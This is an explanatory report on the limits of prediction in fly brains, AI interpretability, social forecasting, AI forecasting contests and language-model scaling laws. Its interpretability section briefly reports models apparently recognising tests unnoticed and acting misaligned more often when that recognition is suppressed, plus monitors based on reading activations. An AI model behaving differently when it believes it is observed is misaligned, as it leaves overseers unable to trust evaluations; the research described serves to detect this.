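Some of those predictions concerned results that biologists already knew, so the best evidence comes from predictions of results they didn't know. Earlier research had suggested that taste neurons known as Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding, but not enough to stop the response to very strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. In a circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses activated the cell strongly, although the synapse counts alone might suggest that both would. A test in living flies confirmed the simulation's result.

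The simulation failed where its assumptions were wrong. A neuron type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every simulated neuron was silent until something excited it, so Phantom had nothing to suppress. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on the kind of drifting chemicals that caused trouble in the worm.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined the fly's wiring with a guess about what the circuit is for. They built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly, but did not know 734 numbers that describe how the cells and synapses behave. They found values for these numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos, much as developers train an AI model. They repeated this 50 times and compared the ten best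 networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used in training.

Some visual neurons respond more to light appearing and others to light disappearing. Biologists knew the preference of 32 types, and the typical response across the ten networks matched all 32. The networks also correctly predicted that the types T4 and T5 detect motion. A network with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but predicted the direction of motion poorly. This method therefore works best where researchers know what a circuit does for the animal, which is easier to work out in the eye than deep inside the brain.

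Researchers can also make predictions about neurons that nobody has yet recorded. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connectome that six types of visual neuron help flies see shapes, and published this as a prediction for others to test. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) used a reconstruction of a whole adult fly brain to trace how a touch on one part of the head leads to grooming aimed at that part.

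The fly researchers asked easier questions than the worm researchers did, so these successes don't show that a fly is more predictable than a worm. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's whole head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond at all, in short and well-studied paths from a sense organ to a movement. Neither fly model includes the animal's hunger or memories, so neither can predict what a particular fly will do next. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has a complete map of one.

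### Networks whose every number we can read

An artificial neural network has no hidden chemicals, and developers can change any of its weights and repeat an experiment exactly. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

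Interpretability researchers can do the controlled experiments that Jonas and Kording wanted for the chip. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a method called activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which the model places in Paris, and saves the numbers that one component produces. She then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and replaces that component's numbers with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps determine the city.

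Researchers have used these methods to explain some mechanisms in full. One is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains "Harry Potter", the first part of the mechanism marks "Potter" as the word that came after "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the second part finds the marked word and makes "Potter" more likely to come next.

It has been much harder to explain a whole model, partly because some neurons seem to have several unrelated jobs. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Two neurons can store three concepts like this:

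| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A network can test for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the number in that concept's row and adding the results. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network gets the right answer if it ignores negative totals. If all three are present, the activities cancel to zero and the information is lost. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. But someone who looks only at neuron 1 will see it react to all three concepts.

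In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argues that this problem is much smaller than most of his colleagues believe. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. With better tools, he and his colleagues now estimate that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs developed them in related steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

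Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. They would still have to find out how the neurons work together. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what each transistor did, and that was not enough to explain the chip.

Researchers may also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found spots of brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some appeared active by chance. With 50,000 spots and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each, about 50 will appear active. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several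 popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

### Turning internal activity into words

In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, which has proved difficult, and that it now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey adds that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable.

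*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a language model's activations, the numbers inside it at one moment, into ordinary words. The method uses two copies of the model. The first receives the activations and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards accurate reproduction, so the description has to carry information about what was happening inside the original model.

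The training doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to read, so in principle the two copies could use words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked important cases with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

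Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it might show "Texas", even if the model never writes that word. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report early results from an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

These tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn a model's activity into text, but its team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence against harmful behaviour.

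### Reading a finished system and foreseeing a new one

Developers can run a finished model on any input to see what it does, so interpretability is most useful for predicting its behaviour in conditions they haven't tested. For example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The original result would have poorly predicted the model's behaviour when it didn't recognise a test.

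None of this works on an untrained model, because it has no weights to read. Biologists have an advantage here. One fly's wiring is a good guide to another's, so Shiu and colleagues could use a map of one fly's brain to predict how others would behave. A new AI model, by contrast, may differ from the last one in size, data and training.

Some regularities carry over between models. Kendiukhov cites a study of 34 language models in which every model with more than one layer developed induction heads. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Someone planning a network of a new size could reasonably expect the same pattern. Other researchers study networks during training, partly to look for internal signs that precede a new ability. But researchers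 learned these regularities by watching networks form, and those found in today's models may not hold for a superhuman one.

Comparing AI to the brain makes finished models seem harder to understand than they are, because developers can copy, run and alter them in ways no biologist can with a brain. The comparison may also make future models seem easier to predict than they are, because AI companies can change their models' design within months, while evolution changes a species' brain slowly.

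## Tests of how well social outcomes can be forecast

Nobody can restart a society the way Jonas and Kording could restart their chip and run the same game again. So when a forecast about a society fails, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster lacked information or the outcome depended on chance. In the 2000s, three researchers at Columbia University avoided this problem by creating a small market for music and running eight copies of it side by side.

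### One market, eight histories

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, report that they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands on a site called Music Lab. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. A computer randomly placed each of the others in one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

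The people who could not see the counts chose independently, so Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity among them as a measure of its quality. They then measured how unequal and how unpredictable success was in the eight worlds.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. All eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the differences in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and the average would be 6. Two groups differ a little even if nobody influences anyone, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at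 random, a thousand times, and measured the differences between the halves. The differences between the eight worlds were larger.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. The second time, people who could see the download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second experiment.

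The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

A simple model shows how much difference influence can make. Suppose 1,000 listeners each pick one of two equally good songs. If they choose independently, with equal probability for each song, the first song gets between 47% and 53% of the picks in about 95% of worlds. Suppose instead that each song starts with one download, and each listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Every final result from 0 to 1,000 picks is then equally likely, and the first song ends up between 47% and 53% in only about 6% of worlds. In each world its share soon settles, but the level varies from world to world.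 Real listeners also have their own tastes, so influence in Music Lab was much weaker than this.

Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent. They argue that because the worlds had identical songs and indistinguishable groups of people, knowing more about either would not remove it. Their argument is convincing for knowledge a record company might have, such as the average tastes of teenagers. But the worlds contained different individuals, who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew exactly what each visitor would like, and when they would arrive, could in principle have simulated the early downloads. The experiment therefore shows a limit on what any realistic forecaster could predict, but not on what Bedau's supercalculator could.

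It also helps to explain why hits seem obvious afterwards. Listeners within one world largely agree about which songs are good, so an observer who sees only that world may conclude that the hits succeeded because of their quality.

Unlike buyers in real markets, Music Lab's participants could not talk to one another and saw no advertisements or reviews. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real life. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the popularity chart so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

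### How far a post will spread

If we could rerun an event many times, we could calculate the best possible forecast. Take the number of people who share a post on social media. Its variance, a standard measure of how much a number varies, has two parts:

total variance = variance between the averages of different posts + average variance between reruns of the same post

Even a forecaster who knew everything about a post except how chance events would turn out could do no better than predict its average over all reruns. So

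highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance between reruns ÷ total variance)

Suppose half of all posts get 10 shares on average and the other half get 30, and the number of shares for any one post has a variance of 100 between reruns. Each average is 10 away from the overall average of 20, which adds 10², or 100, to the variance. The total variance is 200, so even with better data or a better model, R² cannot exceed 1 − 100/200, or 0.5.

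Travis Martin, Watts and colleagues applied this reasoning to the spread of Twitter posts in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). Even with an enormous amount of data about users, the content of their posts and how far their earlier posts had spread, their best model explained less than half of the variance in how widely new posts spread. They could not rerun Twitter, so they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network with a similar structure. Forecasts in the simulation could be more accurate than theirs on Twitter, but only with perfect knowledge of a very uniform system. Small errors in judging a post's quality greatly reduced the best possible accuracy. The researchers concluded that forecasts could not realistically be much more accurate than their own, although this depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter.

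Forecasts improve once a post has begun to spread. In 2014 Justin Cheng and colleagues predicted whether Facebook photos that people had already reshared five times would reach at least double that number. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The speed of the first few reshares was especially informative. These predictions use data on how the post began to spread, so they are not *ex ante* forecasts.

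Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013), in *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science*, argue that social scientists have blamed chance for their own mistakes. They say standard methods predict badly because their users measure the wrong features and assume that a model that explains the past will also predict the future. The Facebook result supports their point about features, since early signs of spread proved so informative. In Music Lab, however, better measurement of the songs could not remove some of the unpredictability.

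### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge was a larger test of whether better methods help. The organisers, who again included Salganik, used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. They gave other researchers nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age fifteen:

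- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

Participants built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers held back other outcomes to test the predictions.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models to predict six life outcomes, many using modern machine learning, and none predicted well. The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is still √0.8, or about 89%, of the error from predicting the average for everyone. The best models were also only slightly better than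 a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and a fourth that was usually the same outcome at age nine.

Most of the teams' models made large errors on the same families, whatever their method, which suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem. But all the teams had the same data, so the outcomes might still be predictable with other information. A teenager's grades, for example, may depend on a teacher, a friend or an illness that the data did not include.

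Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed, and published their conclusions in 2024. They distinguish two sources of error. Some error would remain even if researchers knew exactly how the available variables relate to an outcome, because the variables leave out important facts and some events have not happened yet. The rest arises because researchers have too few cases to learn that relationship accurately. Data on more families would reduce only the second kind of error. They expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

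Larger datasets help with some outcomes. Also in 2024, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues described a model they trained on the official records of millions of people in Denmark. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job or a diagnosis, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They tested whether it could predict death within four years, using a sample of people aged 35 to 65 in which about half had died. The model was right about 78% of the time. But age and illness make death easier to predict than eviction. Far fewer than half of people that age in the general population die within four years, so the model would raise many false alarms if a health service used it to screen everyone.

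### Why averages are easier

Language models can now predict many results of social science experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message about climate change or voting, and others read a different message or none. Both groups then answer the same questions, and the difference between their average answers is the effect of the message.

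Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to answer as many different Americans would. They averaged its answers to predict effects, then compared these predictions with 476 effects measured in experiments. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. GPT-4 predicted the effects at least as well as the study's human forecasters. For experiments whose results had not been published, and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. GPT-4 was better at ranking effects by size than at predicting their exact size, which it tended to exaggerate.

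In 2025 Akaash Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on data from 210 such experiments, with about 400,000 participants in total. For experiments left out of its training data, its predictions of how people's answers would be distributed were 26% closer to the real distributions than the original model's.

Individual answers are harder to predict. Also in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models given a long record of one person's survey answers and instructed to answer as that person would. Over 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2. Joon Sung Park and colleagues got better results in 2024 by interviewing 1,052 people for about two hours each. Models given the interviews matched people's answers to a standard opinion survey about 85% as accurately as the people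 matched their own answers two weeks later. Long interviews may be more useful for predicting a person's stable opinions than their reactions to something new.

Arithmetic explains much of why averages are easier to forecast than individuals. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%. Because nobody can tell whom it will persuade, the forecast for any one person hardly changes. But if 2,000 people see the message and 2,000 don't, chance typically shifts the difference in support between the groups by only about 1.6 points, so a forecaster who predicts a rise will almost certainly be right.

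However, this works because the participants answer alone. When people copy one another, as in the two-song example, chance does not cancel out, and a song's share of the picks would remain just as uncertain with a million listeners. GPT-4's success with surveys is therefore weak evidence that fashions, bank runs or political movements can be forecast, even though the same kinds of people take part in them.

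### Experts, superforecasters and distant dates

Researchers can test forecasts of outcomes that no experiment can repeat by asking many people for predictions and waiting to see what happens. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s, after noticing that respected Cold War analysts fundamentally disagreed about where the conflict was heading. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the forecasts were barely more accurate than chance. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

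Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that forecast is (*p* − *o*)². A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Tetlock later found people who did much better. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a contest in forecasting world events, with most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. A small group, whom he called superforecasters, stayed among the most accurate from year to year, so their accuracy reflected skill as well as luck. The project also found that teams were more accurate than people who worked alone.

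Forecasts are less accurate for events further in the future. Tetlock reported that his experts' accuracy declined towards chance for events about five years away. Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers were about events 100 days away.

The decline is faster for some subjects than for others. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting where national borders would change. A nuclear programme takes years and needs particular materials and skills, so specialists can see signs of one long before a test.

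### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts.

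Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
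| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models led to all four events, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise about the speed of progress. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give a chance of about three in 100,000 of all four happening.

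However, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median specialist 600,000.

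Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual forecaster failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but predicting no change would have been badly wrong about AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

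The organisers had hoped to learn whose warnings about the distant future to trust most, but they found no link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November, mathematicians had an AI proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This event alone does not prove that the forecast was bad, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence.

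### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

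Harford reports that, as of October, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so someone who always says 50% gets 50 and someone who is always certain and right gets 100. Harford notes that even the top score is far below what an omniscient forecaster would get. Someone who said 89% each time and was right 89% of the time would score about 69.

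Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, while AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but Good Judgment says this correction grows less reliable over time. The company also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. A system that did this would repeat the market's mistakes. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

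Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid some of these problems, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots have no access to the professionals' forecasts. In a contest in the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters competed as a team against ten of the best AI bots on 99 questions. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

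In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives the bot team's score in each season, where 0 means that the teams did equally well and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
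| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Each team's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team would lead by 20 points if, for example, it gave the right answer a probability of 61% and the other team gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to 50.13% against 50%. Wilson found that a difference this small could easily be due to chance. On an individual ranking, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

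In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In August, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with one of the companies that build these systems, compares the contests to exhibition matches and warns against concluding that the machines are equal to people. But he thinks their speed is an enormous advantage. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

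Some of what people failed to predict was therefore predictable with more work. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026) calls it the key question whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass. That question is still open. People and machines may have similar scores because both are near a limit that the events themselves impose, or because the machines are passing the human level as they improve. If the best systems' scores stop improving even as their models and data get better, the first explanation will become more likely.

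### Questions that nobody has asked

Contests test forecasters only on questions that someone thought to ask. In Music Lab, the 48 songs were known from the start, and forecasters only had to say how each would do. In a real market, the next hit may be in a style that does not exist yet. The 2022 tournament could include a question about the Mathematical Olympiad because researchers had already proposed it as a goal for AI. Questions also need a clear answer by a fixed date, usually within months, so contests reveal little about slow or unfamiliar changes. Researchers who surveyed experts about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in general, could write the question only because they had already seen the result.

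AI systems could help by proposing questions, and Cassi's system already writes smaller questions for itself. To judge how well they do this, someone would have to count the important events their questions missed, which the usual scores don't measure.

Decision-makers also want to know what will happen if they act. Alexander distinguishes conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins the next election, from causal questions, such as whether that party's victory would make a recession more likely. The answers can differ because a weak economy may both help the party win and lead to a recession. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test.

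Causal forecasts are especially hard to check because we can see what happens with a change or without it, but not both. The institute's researchers therefore plan to use *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the range of outcomes with and without the change. Music Lab's eight worlds used the same idea. However, *Freeciv*'s rules are fixed, so players cannot invent a technology that its programmers did not include.

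## Experiments on predicting the abilities of language models

Developers can train a small, cheap language model before a large, expensive one and check whether the small model's results predict the large model's. Since 2020, they have forecast the loss of large models quite well this way, but their forecasts of particular skills have been less reliable.

### Scaling laws

A model's loss is the average of its losses on each token, or piece of a word, in a long test text. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it as the next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Some researchers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which would be 10 here.

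In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who also co-founded Anthropic, showed with colleagues that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used formula in 2022. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give it in other letters, but researchers often write it as

L(N, D) = e + a/N<sup>α</sup> + b/D<sup>β</sup>

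where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to smaller models. The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little text.

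Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that e is 1.7, a and b are both 400, and α and β are both 1/3:

| Weights | Tokens | Penalty for few weights | Penalty for little text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 64 billion | 8 billion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 64 billion | 64 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

No model trained on only 8 billion tokens can get below 1.9, however large it is. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the model in the last row needs 64 times as many as the one in the second row. This increase reduces the sum of the two penalties from 0.4 to 0.2, and halving it again would take another 64-fold increase in operations.

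A company that knows the five constants can therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. But a law that seems to fit can still lead to a bad plan. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that N should grow much faster than D, so developers trained several early models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate. Other researchers then traced the disagreement to details of method, including how carefully each team had tuned its small models' hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure, such as how far each step shifts the weights.

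Lourie and colleagues measured how much this tuning matters. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

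Researchers still lack a good theory of why scaling laws hold, but averaging is probably part of the reason. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each at an unpredictable moment, its average loss can still fall smoothly. But averaging also hides when the model learns each skill. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0 when the model learns to add. Its average loss then falls by 0.000005, too little to notice.

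### Sudden gains and the choice of measure

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) introduced the idea of emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from smaller models. "Large Language Models and Emergence" (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts a well-known example from three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

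Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the measure. If researchers count an answer only when every part of it is right, they give no credit for partial progress. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is the accuracy per token multiplied by itself ten times:

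| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy per token could rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.95 as models grow, and the skill would still seem to come from nowhere.

The addition scores fit this explanation. If each sum had a three-digit answer and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. The first gain, of 21 points, came with about one doubling in model size, and the second, of 50 points, came with nearly four, so accuracy per digit rose more slowly per doubling the second time. Real errors are not independent, since one missed carry may spoil several digits, and three models are too few to establish a trend. But the scores alone do not show that the ability to add improved suddenly.

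By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, forecasters can extrapolate a model's accuracy per token, but the forecast has to be precise. Someone who predicts an accuracy of 0.9 when the truth is 0.95 will expect 35% of ten-token answers to be right instead of 60%. Longer answers require even more precision. For a hundred tokens, an accuracy of 0.99 per token gives 37% of whole answers right, and 0.999 gives 90%. People who use a model to write a program or transfer money usually need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in that percentage matters to them even if accuracy per token improved smoothly.

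The argument also does not cover every case. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how general it is, and that some think the gains come from larger models making better use of examples and instructions in a prompt.

The size of a jump in measured ability can depend on the scale as well as the scoring rule. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but no known scale of AI ability has equal steps. A rise from 50% to 60% on a test may therefore be a smaller or larger improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. Without a scale with equal steps, a forecaster can predict a particular score but cannot determine whether ability itself will jump.

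### Skills that follow the loss and skills that do not

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often researchers could extrapolate a skill from the loss. Using results on 46 standard tests from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, they checked whether the models' scores on each test lay close to a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. The scores did so on only 18 tests, or 39%.

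The other 28 were irregular in several ways. On some tests, scores got worse as the loss improved, or changed direction along the way. Some scores had no trend or were too noisy to show one. Others stayed flat and then rose sharply, as in the examples of Wei and colleagues.

The trend also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections of web text seemed equally good at HellaSwag at any given loss. When they measured it on computer code, models trained on one collection seemed much better. On another test, switching from web text to code reversed which collection seemed better, although the models and their scores were the same.

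Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tests that two research groups had both used. On three of them, the two groups' results showed clearly different trends. On one test of common sense, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean line in the other's, perhaps because the first group had offered fewer answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while the other group's models covered a wider range of losses and did show one.

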